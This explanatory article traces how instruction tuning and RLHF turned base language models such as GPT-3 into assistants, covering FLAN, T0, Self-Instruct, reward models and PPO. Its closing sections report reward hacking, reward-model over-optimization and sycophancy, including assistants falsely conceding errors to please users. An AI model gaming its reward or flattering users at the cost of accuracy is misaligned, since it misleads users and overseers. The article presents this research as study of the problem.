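# Instruction tuning, human feedback and the rise of general-purpose AI assistants

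## What could language models do before they were trained to follow instructions?

Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are methods for training a language model, a computer program that predicts text, to do what its user asks. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on many written requests, each paired with a good response. In RLHF, people compare the model's responses, and developers use those judgements to train it to give the kind people prefer. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers applied both methods to models that until then had only continued whatever text they received. The American company OpenAI brought the result to the public when it launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

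### Predicting the next word

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary will come next. In an example from Barolo's *From Tokens to Agents* (2026), after the words "The study found that", a model might put 8% on "participants", 6% on "women", 5% on "men" and 3% on "students", with the remaining 78% spread over thousands of other tokens.

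To produce text, the software picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this process until it picks a token that marks the end or the text reaches a length limit. The software usually picks tokens at random, weighted by their probabilities, so the same opening can lead to different continuations.

Training relies on the same prediction. Developers take existing text, have the model predict each token from the ones before it, and score the prediction by the probability it gave to the token that really came next. The usual score, or loss, is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

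$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $N$ is the number of tokens. If the sentence in Barolo's example continued with "participants", that position adds −ln 0.08, or about 2.5, to the sum. "Students" would have added about 3.5, because the model gave it a lower probability. After each batch of text, the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the loss falls a little.

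Training a model to predict the next word requires no human labeling because the right answers are already in the text, so developers can use about as much text as they can collect. Knowledge and skills help a model make these predictions. A model that gives high probability to "Paris" after "The capital of France is" must somehow have stored the fact, and one that predicts the last line of a worked sum does better if it can add. This first and largest stage of training is called pretraining, and a model that has had no other training is called a base model.

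### GPT-3 and the prompt as a way of setting a task

The most important base model in this history is OpenAI's GPT-3. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) described it in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. It had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. About 60% of the training mix came from a filtered crawl of the web, and most of the rest came from a second web collection, two sets of books and English Wikipedia. Its predecessor, GPT-2, worked in much the same way but had 1.5 billion parameters. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) reports that workshop participants found it remarkable that GPT-3's new abilities came merely from more parameters and more data.

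At the time, language researchers mostly built a separate system for each task. They would take a pretrained model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as question-and-answer pairs or sentences with their translations. Each new task needed its own dataset, typically with thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. Brown and colleagues objected that these datasets are hard to collect for many useful tasks, such as critiquing a short story. They also pointed out that a large model fine-tuned on narrow data can learn accidental patterns in that data, so that its test score overstates its ability at the task.

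They left GPT-3's parameters alone and put the task into the prompt, the text that the model has to continue. In the zero-shot setting the prompt holds a description of the task and no worked examples. In the one-shot setting it holds one example. In the few-shot setting it holds as many as fit, typically 10 to 100, since GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at once. One of their few-shot tasks was correcting English grammar. A prompt in their format, with new sentences, looks like this:

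```
Poor English input: She have two brothers.
Good English output: She has two brothers.
Poor English input: He goed home by bus.
Good English output: He went home by bus.
Poor English input: The letters was late.
Good English output:
```

The prompt is a document with an obvious pattern and no request, and the most likely next words are "The letters were late." Predicting the text also completes the task, which is why the method works on a model that can only predict. In the experiment, GPT-3 corrected most of the sentences well, but it dropped the word "cheap" from a sentence about renting a house, which changed the meaning.

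How much the examples helped varied a great deal from task to task. These are some of GPT-3's accuracies, in percent, from Brown and colleagues:

| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| Factual questions (WebQuestions) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
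| Removing stray characters from a word | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |

On TriviaQA, GPT-3 with no examples beat the 50.1% scored by T5-11B, a model that other researchers had fine-tuned for the task. It was well behind on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, where it averaged 71.8 with examples against 89.0 for the best fine-tuned system. When asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, it did no better than chance.

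The LAMBADA row shows most clearly that examples help by specifying the task. The test is to predict the final word of a passage, but nothing in the zero-shot prompt indicates that exactly one word should follow, so the model also gives probability to longer continuations that are good English. Several fill-in-the-blank examples make the format clear, and accuracy rises by ten points. A single example is too few to establish the pattern, and accuracy falls below the zero-shot score. On this test at least, the weak zero-shot result is partly due to uncertainty about the task rather than inability to do it.

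That explanation does not cover every row of the table. Removing stray characters from words is such an artificial task that the pretraining data probably contained little like it, and Brown and colleagues thought GPT-3 might be learning such tasks from the prompt. But they thought it must have learned to translate during pretraining. They left open where most tasks fall between these two cases.

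### A request is text to continue

GPT-3 could do many tasks if the prompt was written in the right way. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes how users had to coax it with "carefully engineered text prompts". Plain requests often went wrong, and the best-known examples come from the work on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with human feedback.

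Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, gave GPT-3 and InstructGPT an instruction in French to write a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece. InstructGPT began a story in which the frog was lost, exhausted and looking for a time machine. GPT-3 instead produced three more writing assignments in fluent French, with themes fairly close to the original but no frog. They were for stories about a child who wants to know all about the games of the gods and ends up inside one of their tales, a young man's adventure in a distant age, and a schoolchild with an imaginary friend.

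The same thing happened in English. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, GPT-3 replied with four more requests, for explanations of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution, according to OpenAI. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at the company, told Axios for *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 was guessing what pattern the words would belong to "on a random webpage". If so, the output was reasonable, because a bare one-line instruction to write a story most likely comes from a page of classroom exercises or writing prompts, where the next line is another exercise.

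These examples can make GPT-3 seem less capable than it was. Ouyang and colleagues chose the prompts to illustrate a point, though they did not select among the outputs, and they gave GPT-3 no surrounding text to help it. They also say that GPT-3 can perform tasks like these when prompted more carefully. In another of their examples, they showed GPT-3 a short computer program and asked what one of its variables was for. GPT-3 continued the text as a multiple-choice test, listing four options. Over repeated runs, however, it answered the question about half the time, so both an answer and a test were probable continuations of the prompt.

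Regular users of GPT-3 learned to imagine a document in which the thing they wanted would come next, and then write the first part of it. Ouyang and colleagues give illustrative examples of the prompts that customers sent to GPT-3 and InstructGPT. Someone using InstructGPT could ask for a summary that a second-grade student would understand, and paste in the text. A GPT-3 user with the same need wrote that a second grader had asked what a passage meant, included the passage, and ended with "I rephrased it for him in plain terms" and a colon. Another GPT-3 user, who wanted names for a baby boy, began a numbered list with Alfred and Theo and stopped after the number 3.

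Language models could continue a prompt with the wrong kind of text, even when the prompt's purpose was obvious. When Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 a plausible opening sentence for a news article, it often continued with replies, as if the sentence were a tweet. They fixed this by putting three complete news articles before the new headline. American readers then distinguished GPT-3's short articles from human ones 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model evidently could already write news, but the prompt had to show that news was wanted.

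Later base models behave this way too. Barolo compared the base version of a recent small model, Ministral 3B, with the version its makers had tuned to follow instructions. The base version treated an instruction as a passage to complete, while the tuned version replied to it.

### What "assistant" meant at the time

Most people who used something called an assistant in 2020 were talking to Siri, Alexa or Google Assistant. Apple released Siri in October 2011, and Amazon released Alexa in 2014. Alexa used small machine-learning models and thousands of hand-written rules to turn what a person said into an action, as Goldman (2024) reports in *How Amazon blew Alexa's shot to dominate AI*. Siri has similar technical origins, and neither assistant grew out of anything like GPT-3.

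*Just ASK* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2017), a paper by Amazon engineers, describes how outside developers could add a "skill" to Alexa. The developer first lists the skill's intents, which are the things a user might want done, and gives sample sentences for each. An intent can have slots, which are blanks for details. When a user speaks, Alexa converts the sound to text, decides which intent the text matches, and fills in the slots. For example, a question about tomorrow's horoscope becomes the intent GetHoroscope with the slot Date set to tomorrow. Alexa sends the intent and its slots to the developer's program, which returns something for Alexa to read out or play. Kumar and colleagues compare this to a function call in a computer program, with the intent as the function and the slots as its parameters.

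By November 2017, developers had built more than 25,000 skills for Alexa. Each new ability required someone to anticipate the request and write code for it. While a skill was open, the user could not use Alexa's built-in functions. The New York Times, in a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Declares That Voice Assistants Have Lost*, called all three products "command-and-control systems" that understand a finite list of requests. When a user asked for anything else, the assistants could only say that they could not help.

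Voice assistants and GPT-3 had nearly opposite limitations, but both made users adapt how they phrased requests. Alexa treated everything users said as a command, but could carry out only the commands its developers had provided for. A former Amazon scientist told Goldman that customers had taken to "talking in Alexa language", clipped phrases they knew would work. GPT-3 could write on almost any subject but was not built to recognize commands, so its users had taken to writing the openings of imaginary documents.

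### The gap between prediction and the user's wishes

The loss that trains a base model measures how much probability the model gave to the text that actually came next, regardless of whether anyone would find that text useful. In 2020, Brown and colleagues noted that their objective weighted every token equally, regardless of which ones were important to get right, and that users had to force each task into the form of a prediction. They suggested that useful systems, such as virtual assistants, might be better thought of as "taking goal-directed actions", and named learning the objective from humans as one way forward. Two years later, Ouyang and colleagues called the objective misaligned because predicting the next token on a web page is different from following the user's instructions helpfully and safely.

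A larger model would therefore not close the gap by itself. Scale did make GPT-3 much better at using examples in the prompt. The 175-billion-parameter version added two-digit numbers without error, while the 13-billion-parameter version got about half right. But if exercises usually follow exercises on the web, a perfect predictor of web text, given the line about the frog, would still mostly write more exercises, though they would be more convincing than a smaller model's.

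Developers could use instruction tuning, which keeps the prediction objective but trains the model further on documents in which a good response always follows a request, so that the most likely continuation of a request becomes an answer to it. Or they could change what the training rewards and score whole responses by how well people like them, which is the idea behind RLHF.

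## How did fine-tuning on written instructions teach models new tasks?

Instruction tuning needs many requests paired with good responses. In 2021 researchers had few such pairs, but they had many labelled datasets built to train and test single-purpose systems. Several groups rewrote those datasets as instructions and fine-tuned models on them. They then tested whether a model could follow instructions for kinds of task it had not been fine-tuned on.

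### Turning a dataset into instructions

One common task is natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each item in an inference dataset has a premise, a hypothesis and a number for the correct label: 0 if the premise implies the hypothesis, 2 if it contradicts it, and 1 if it does neither. To make an instruction, someone writes a template with blanks for the two sentences. Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, give one that asks whether the hypothesis is also true if the premise is, and that turns the three labels into "yes", "maybe" and "no". Applied to an invented item, it works like this:

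```
Original item
  Premise:    The museum closes at five every day.
  Hypothesis: Visitors can enter the museum at eight in the evening.
  Label:      2

Training example
  Input:  If "The museum closes at five every day" is true, is it also
          true that "Visitors can enter the museum at eight in the evening"?
  Answer: no
```

A program fills in the template for every item, so one human-written sentence can produce thousands of training examples. Researchers usually wrote several templates per dataset to vary the wording. Some templates reversed the task. For example, film reviews labelled positive or negative can also be used to train a model to write a positive or negative review on request.

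The training is still next-token prediction, but Webson and colleagues counted only the answer's tokens in the loss. In the museum example, training raises the probability of "no" after the question but does not teach the model to predict the question.

The value of the final test depends on what counts as a new task. Training on one natural language inference dataset also prepares a model for the others. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) therefore sorted 62 datasets into 12 clusters by type of task and kept a whole cluster out of training whenever they tested on it. For the inference tests, they also left out paraphrase detection because it is similar to inference. This meant training a separate model for each cluster they tested.

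### FLAN and its base model

Wei and colleagues at Google called their model FLAN. They started from a base model with 137 billion parameters and wrote ten templates for each dataset. Fine-tuning covered about 250 million tokens, compared with 2.49 trillion in the pretraining dataset, and took around 60 hours on 128 cores of Google's own chips.

Without any worked examples, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. That count is somewhat generous to FLAN because it uses the template that did best on a separate set of development examples for each dataset. Comparing FLAN with its own base model shows the effect of fine-tuning more directly. Bosma and Wei (2021) report in *Introducing FLAN* that it improved on zero-shot prompting of the base model in 21 of the 25 tasks. The table gives some of Wei and colleagues' results, with FLAN's scores averaged over templates. The base model received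 GPT-3's prompts because it could not use plain instructions.

| Task | Base model, zero-shot | Base model, few-shot | FLAN, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2, % correct) | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| Inference (ANLI R1, % correct) | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 |
| Choosing a story's ending (StoryCloze, % correct) | 79.5 | 83.7 | 92.2 |
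| Turning database records into sentences (WebNLG, ROUGE-L) | 11.8 | 56.5 | 43.4 |

BLEU and ROUGE-L measure how closely a model's text matches a reference text.

The base model could already translate French and judge film reviews if the prompt contained a few examples. Fine-tuning mostly removed the need for examples on those two tasks, so "teaching new tasks" is too strong. In the inference row, examples did not help the base model at all, yet FLAN gained eight points without training on any inference data. Some of what it learned from other tasks must have carried over. For database records, a few examples helped more than FLAN's training did, probably because they show the expected output format.

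FLAN improved little on tasks that already consist of finishing a sentence or paragraph. It beat its base model on only three of seven such tests of common sense and pronoun reference. An instruction adds nothing when the text to be continued makes the task obvious, and it can even hurt performance. On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the best continuation of a passage, Webson and colleagues' own tuned model scored 33.65% with instructions in the prompt and 57.93% without them.

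### More tasks, and the puzzle of small models

Wei and colleagues held out three task clusters and trained on one to seven of the others. The average score on the held-out clusters rose with each added training cluster except sentiment analysis, and had not levelled off by the seventh. Fine-tuning improved performance on the held-out tasks for models with 68 and 137 billion parameters, but worsened it for models with 8 billion or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning the roughly 40 training tasks might use up a small model's whole capacity.

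Results from other groups count against that explanation. Webson and colleagues trained T0, a model with 11 billion parameters. They held out four types of task from training and tested the model on 11 datasets from those tasks. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on nine of them, though it was about a sixteenth of the size. A version with 3 billion parameters also improved on held-out tasks. Webson and colleagues point to two differences from FLAN that might account for this. Their base model, Google's T5, had first learned to fill in missing pieces of text and only later to continue it. Their prompts were also more varied, because 36 contributors wrote them and were encouraged to be creative. In one prompt, an administrator of the website Quora asks whether two questions are similar enough to merge. Webson and colleagues did not test either explanation separately.

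An even smaller model had already benefited somewhat from written instructions. In April 2021, Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues introduced Natural Instructions, a collection of 61 tasks with 193,000 examples, in *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*. They took the instructions from guidelines written for the paid online workers who helped make nine existing datasets. These guidelines are much longer than FLAN's templates and include things to avoid and examples of wrong answers. They used the guidelines to train BART, a model with only 140 million parameters. On tasks it had not seen, BART did 19% better with instructions than without.

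*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022), the much larger successor to Natural Instructions, gathered 1,616 tasks in 55 languages from 88 contributors. The researchers trained versions of T5 on part of the collection and measured the effects of adding tasks and adding examples separately. Each doubling of the number of tasks raised the score on unseen tasks by roughly the same amount, up to the 757 English tasks available for training. Adding examples of the same task stopped helping at about 64, whereas in ordinary fine-tuning thousands of examples of one task are useful. Once a model has seen enough examples to recognize a task, more of them teach it little about other tasks.

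Google scaled up FLAN in 2022 to 1,836 tasks and 15 million examples, and applied the training to models with up to 540 billion parameters. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) studied which parts of the new mixture mattered by fine-tuning the same 3-billion-parameter T5 on different collections. One test was MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The T5 trained on the 2022 collection scored 50.3% without examples in the prompt. It scored 41.4% when trained on the 2021 FLAN data and 46.1% when trained on an expanded version of T0's data. OPT-IML-Max, which had 175 billion parameters and its own instruction tuning, scored 49.1%.

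The number of tasks was only part of the reason. When Longpre and colleagues removed the reversed tasks, the MMLU score fell from 50.3% to 41.7%. They also found that including examples in a tenth of the training prompts improved results by more than two points even on prompts without examples. However, MMLU is an easier test of generalization than Wei and colleagues' held-out clusters, because the fine-tuning data included plenty of other question answering, though not MMLU's own questions.

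### Instructions written by models

Rewritten datasets cover only the tasks that researchers had thought to build datasets for. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that even their large collection leans towards short responses, whereas people might ask an assistant for an essay or a travel plan. *Self-Instruct* (2022) observes that writing new examples by hand is slow because it takes imagination to invent tasks and expertise to answer them. The paper instead used a language model to write both the tasks and the answers.

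The process starts with 175 tasks written by people. Researchers prompt a base model with some of them, and it generates new ones in the same style, such as "write an essay about school safety". Software discards poor or repetitive instructions and adds the rest to the pool, which is used to generate more. The model also generates the responses, and the researchers fine-tune it on these pairs. Longpre and colleagues list the GPT-3 version of this dataset at 82,000 examples. Because the model learns from its own output, the process adds very little outside knowledge, so any improvement has to come from making the model follow instructions more reliably.

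According to *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023), the developers of Stanford's Alpaca used the Self-Instruct method to generate requests but took the responses from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which could already follow instructions. Training a model on a stronger model's outputs is called distillation. A later version of the dataset, with about 52,000 examples, replaced the responses with ones from GPT-4. Distillation let other developers get good demonstrations without employing people to write them, but it also passed on the stronger model's mistakes.

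### What does a model learn from the instruction?

Wei and colleagues tested whether the instructions themselves mattered, or whether practice on many tasks would help just as much without them, by fine-tuning FLAN's base model with the instructions removed. A translation example, for instance, was just an English sentence followed by its French version. Given normal instructions on four held-out clusters, this model averaged 37.3, against 55.2 for FLAN. That comparison is slightly unfair, because the model had never seen an instruction before the test. But another model, which had a short label such as "Translation: WMT'14 to French" in both training and testing, still averaged only 47.0.

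Mishra and colleagues also found that adding training tasks improved BART's results on new tasks only if the prompts included instructions. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a T5 model trained and tested with only each dataset's name and category scored 21.2 on unseen tasks. With full task definitions it scored 45.0, and with definitions and two examples it scored 54.3. The models were clearly relying on the content of the instructions to perform new tasks.

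What the models learned was also tied to the form of the instructions. Wang and colleagues tested T0, which had done well on short prompts in earlier experiments, on their own test tasks. It scored 32.3, barely above the 30.2 of an untuned T5 of the same size. Their own model of that size, Tk-Instruct, scored 62.0 and outscored the much larger InstructGPT. They suspect that T0 did badly because their instructions were so different in style from its training prompts.

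Researchers have also questioned how much the meaning of a prompt matters at all. Webson and colleagues cite earlier work that challenged the idea, and declined to take a position on why prompts help. An automated search for effective prompts, in a 2020 project called AutoPrompt, usually found strings of words that people can hardly understand. More recently, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, damaged the instructions in a training set on purpose. They deleted, shuffled, replaced, inserted or misspelled words, and left the inputs and answers alone. They then fine-tuned versions of two open models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. These are the scores, in percent, of the 8-billion-parameter Llama on undamaged test questions:

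| Training | MMLU (exam questions) | BBH (reasoning puzzles) | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction tuning | 65.8 | 64.5 | 56.3 |
| Normal instructions | 65.8 | 63.0 | 58.4 |
| All instructions damaged | 66.0 | 66.2 | 58.4 |

Damaged instructions did no harm here, and on the reasoning puzzles they worked better than normal ones. Alajrami and colleagues conclude that a model may not need to fully understand an instruction to learn from it.

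The experiment is weaker evidence about understanding than it might seem. Most of the changes affected about a quarter of the words, so the instructions remained largely readable. A person could still follow the shuffled example that begins "Rewrite shorter given paragraph in a easier". The tests are also not very sensitive to instruction tuning, since the untuned model did about as well as the tuned ones. The MMLU prompts contained five worked examples, which show the task even without an instruction. Wei and colleagues' experiment is a stronger test of whether instructions matter, because it removed them completely and measured performance on new types of task.

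Together, the results suggest that models learn to use an instruction as evidence about which task to do, along with the input and any examples. They can still do the task when the instruction is badly damaged, if enough evidence remains. It is reasonable to call this "understanding" if the word means choosing the right task from a description, but T0's failure with longer instructions shows that the ability did not always extend to new ways of describing a task.

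### Choosing instruction data in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on open models still draws on all of these sources. Alajrami and colleagues' training set had 122,806 examples: 52,002 from the GPT-4 version of Alpaca, 55,793 from *Super-NaturalInstructions* and 15,011 from Dolly, which people wrote to reflect practical uses such as brainstorming. They note that developers now often use language models to paraphrase instructions and make a dataset more varied.

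With so much material available, researchers have turned to choosing which examples to train on. Many methods favor responses to which a model already assigns high probability, treating this as a sign of quality. Kadasi, Upperwal and Singh (2026), in *Task-Specificity Score*, argue that a good response can still teach a model little about following instructions. The same sentence might be a correct response to both "answer the question" and "summarize the passage", so the model can learn to produce it without using the instruction.

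Their method has a language model write several other instructions that someone might plausibly give for the same input. A second model then estimates how probable the response is under each of them. The score compares the real instruction with the average of the alternatives:

$$\text{TSS} = \ln \frac{p(Y \mid I, X)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(Y \mid I_k, X)}$$

Here $X$ is the input, $Y$ is the response, $I$ is the real instruction and $I_1$ to $I_K$ are the alternatives. If the response has a probability of 0.2 under the real instruction and an average of 0.02 under the others, the score is ln 10, or about 2.3. If the two probabilities are equal, the score is zero, and the real instruction doesn't help predict the response.

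Kadasi and colleagues tried the method on three small open models, training them on anywhere from 5% of a dataset to all of it. Choosing examples with high scores improved results when the models trained on a small share of the data, and often beat choosing by quality alone. Their analysis may also help explain why damaged instructions harmed Llama so little. They studied Alpaca, Dolly and a subset of *Super-NaturalInstructions*, the same family of data that Alajrami and colleagues used. If the input already reveals the response in many of those examples, scrambling the instruction removes little that the model needed.

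## How does training on human preferences work?

Instruction tuning needs a written response to every request in the training data, whereas RLHF only needs people to compare responses that the model writes. Researchers developed the method on simulated robots and video games before applying it to language.

### From backflips to summaries

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to collect more of it. This suits games that keep score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train programs on tasks that have no score. They showed a person pairs of clips of the program's behavior, each clip one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A separate neural network learned to predict the person's choices, and its output served as the reward.

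On eight simulated robotics tasks, about 700 comparisons per task were enough for the program to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning, which received the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were mixed. The program never got past the first level of Qbert, but it beat ordinary reinforcement learning at a racing game because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

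A year later, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined comparisons with demonstrations by expert players. The resulting programs beat pure imitation of the experts in seven of nine games. The researchers also ran into reward hacking, in which a program earns a high reward through behavior that nobody intended.

OpenAI ran the first large test on language models. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. People read a passage from a book and chose the best of four continuations, looking either for a happy mood or for vivid description. After training on 5,000 of these choices, the model wrote continuations that people preferred to the original model's 88% of the time for mood and 86% for description.

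Training the model to summarize was harder. After training on 60,000 human choices, it copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Copying kept the summaries accurate, and the paid labelers preferred them to human-written ones by a wide margin, but the researchers had wanted more than copied sentences. They had told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but said nothing about copying, and they suspected that some labelers judged accuracy by looking for copied sentences because it was quick.

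Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, therefore worked much more closely with their labelers. They wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and kept checking the labelers' choices against their own. Labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%). The final dataset had 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts.

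A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on these comparisons, wrote summaries that people preferred to the original poster's own 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the posters' summaries, the figure was 43%. Among models with 6.7 billion parameters, longer summaries explain about a third of the gap between the two kinds of training. The result does not show that comparisons are better value than demonstrations, because the larger model learned from whatever Reddit users had written. Testing that would have required an equivalent set of high-quality summaries, which Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect.

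### Why comparing is easier

A person can recognize a good backflip without being able to make a robot do one. Similarly, many people who couldn't write a good short story can tell which of two stories is better. Demonstrations also have to be good, because a model trained to imitate them learns from the poor ones too.

Specifying a reward in advance is harder still. Researchers had often scored summaries with ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference text. When Stiennon and colleagues selected summaries for high ROUGE scores, quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level than when they used a reward learned from people. On summaries from their trained models, ROUGE agreed with labelers only about half the time, no better than chance.

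People are inconsistent when they score responses individually, and asking them to compare responses avoids the need for a shared scale. Ziegler and colleagues first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but good labelers used the scale differently from one another, and their standards drifted as the model's output changed.

Comparing responses can be hard. A labeler may have to choose between a summary with a small error and one that leaves out the main point. When Ziegler and colleagues chose the best of four responses themselves, they agreed with each other only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Researchers also can't tell from a single choice why the labeler made it.

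### The three steps

Ouyang and colleagues used the following procedure for InstructGPT, adapting it from the work on summaries.

The first step is instruction tuning on demonstrations, which are responses people write to a range of prompts. This helps the later steps because a base model might answer a request for a story with more writing assignments, and people's comparisons of those answers would teach it little about writing stories.

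In the second step, developers train the reward model. The fine-tuned model writes several responses to the same prompt, and a person ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward model is a language model, but its final layer produces a single number for a whole response instead of probabilities for the next token.

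Training turns the rankings into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that resembles the Elo system for rating chess players. If the response a person preferred has score $r_w$ and the other has score $r_l$, the predicted chance of that preference is

$$P(w \succ l) = \frac{e^{r_w}}{e^{r_w}+e^{r_l}} = \sigma(r_w - r_l), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of this chance:

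$$L = -\ln \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

Suppose the reward model gives two responses scores of 1.2 and 0.4. The difference is 0.8, which implies a 69% chance that a person prefers the first. If the person does, the loss is −ln 0.69, or about 0.37. If the person prefers the second, the loss is −ln 0.31, or about 1.17, and training makes a larger correction. The loss depends only on the difference, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same result. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all scores so that the human demonstrations had an average score of zero.

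The third step is reinforcement learning. The model writes a response to a prompt, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, while limiting how much the model changes in each update. Because no person has to read these responses, Ziegler and colleagues could train on two million of them using at most 60,000 human choices.

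The full objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, has three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \,\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\ln \pi(z)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the model's response and $z$ is a piece of text from the pretraining data. The model in training is $\pi$, and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the fine-tuned model from the first step, which stays fixed.

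The first part, $r(x,y)$, is the reward model's score. The second is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty reduces the reward for responses that have become much more likely than they were at the start. If a response is now 20 times as likely, the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 3. With β at 0.1, the value Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, the penalty is about 0.3, and a score of 1.2 falls to 0.9.

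The penalty keeps the model near the kinds of text the reward model was trained to score, and discourages it from giving the same response every time. In a test without the penalty, Ziegler and colleagues rewarded a model for positive-sounding text, and one of its continuations of a romantic passage included the words "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

A programming mistake in the same project reversed the sign of the reward, which made the model seek the lowest possible ratings. The mistake also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model still wrote natural language. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon wrote only that kind of text. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished.

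The last term of the objective rewards the model for predicting ordinary text well, and γ sets how much this counts. Ouyang and colleagues added this term because reinforcement learning had made the model worse at some standard language tests.

### Over-optimization

The reward model only approximates what people want. It learns from a limited number of comparisons, and labelers make mistakes or disagree. InstructGPT's labelers also had to guess what the customers who wrote the prompts wanted. Reinforcement learning makes the reward model's errors more serious because it searches for the responses that score highest, including those the reward model overrates.

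Stiennon and colleagues tested this by training models against an early reward model with weaker and weaker KL penalties. At first, people liked the summaries more. With further optimization they liked them less, although the reward model predicted the opposite. One heavily optimized summary, of a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics, began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", and several others ended with "pls halp".

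Measuring the effect precisely would take a very large number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model that had 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller proxy reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold model, optimized a language model against each proxy, and tracked how the gold model scored the results. They also tried a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning called best-of-n sampling, in which the language model generates n responses and the one with the highest proxy score is kept.

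The gold score rose and then fell with both methods. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The constants α and β depend on the proxy, and this β is not the one in the KL penalty. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score for best-of-n peaks at $d = 2$, equivalent to picking from about 150 responses. At $d = 4$ the gold score is back to zero, its value before any optimization, although the proxy score has kept rising.

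Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy's errors were simple random noise, optimizing against it would give smaller gains than expected but would never lower the true score. Since the true score does fall, the errors must have some other structure that optimization can exploit.

Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed or softened the problem, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Surprisingly, the KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model, and had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. The experiment also compares two reward models of similar design, and a proxy could disagree with people in different ways.

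### Sycophancy

Over-optimization can produce obvious nonsense, but a flaw in the human judgements is harder to notice because the people checking the result may share it. The best-known example is sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In one test, the researchers replied to the assistant's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When users suggested a wrong answer while saying they were unsure, accuracy fell by as much as 27%. The assistants also praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it.

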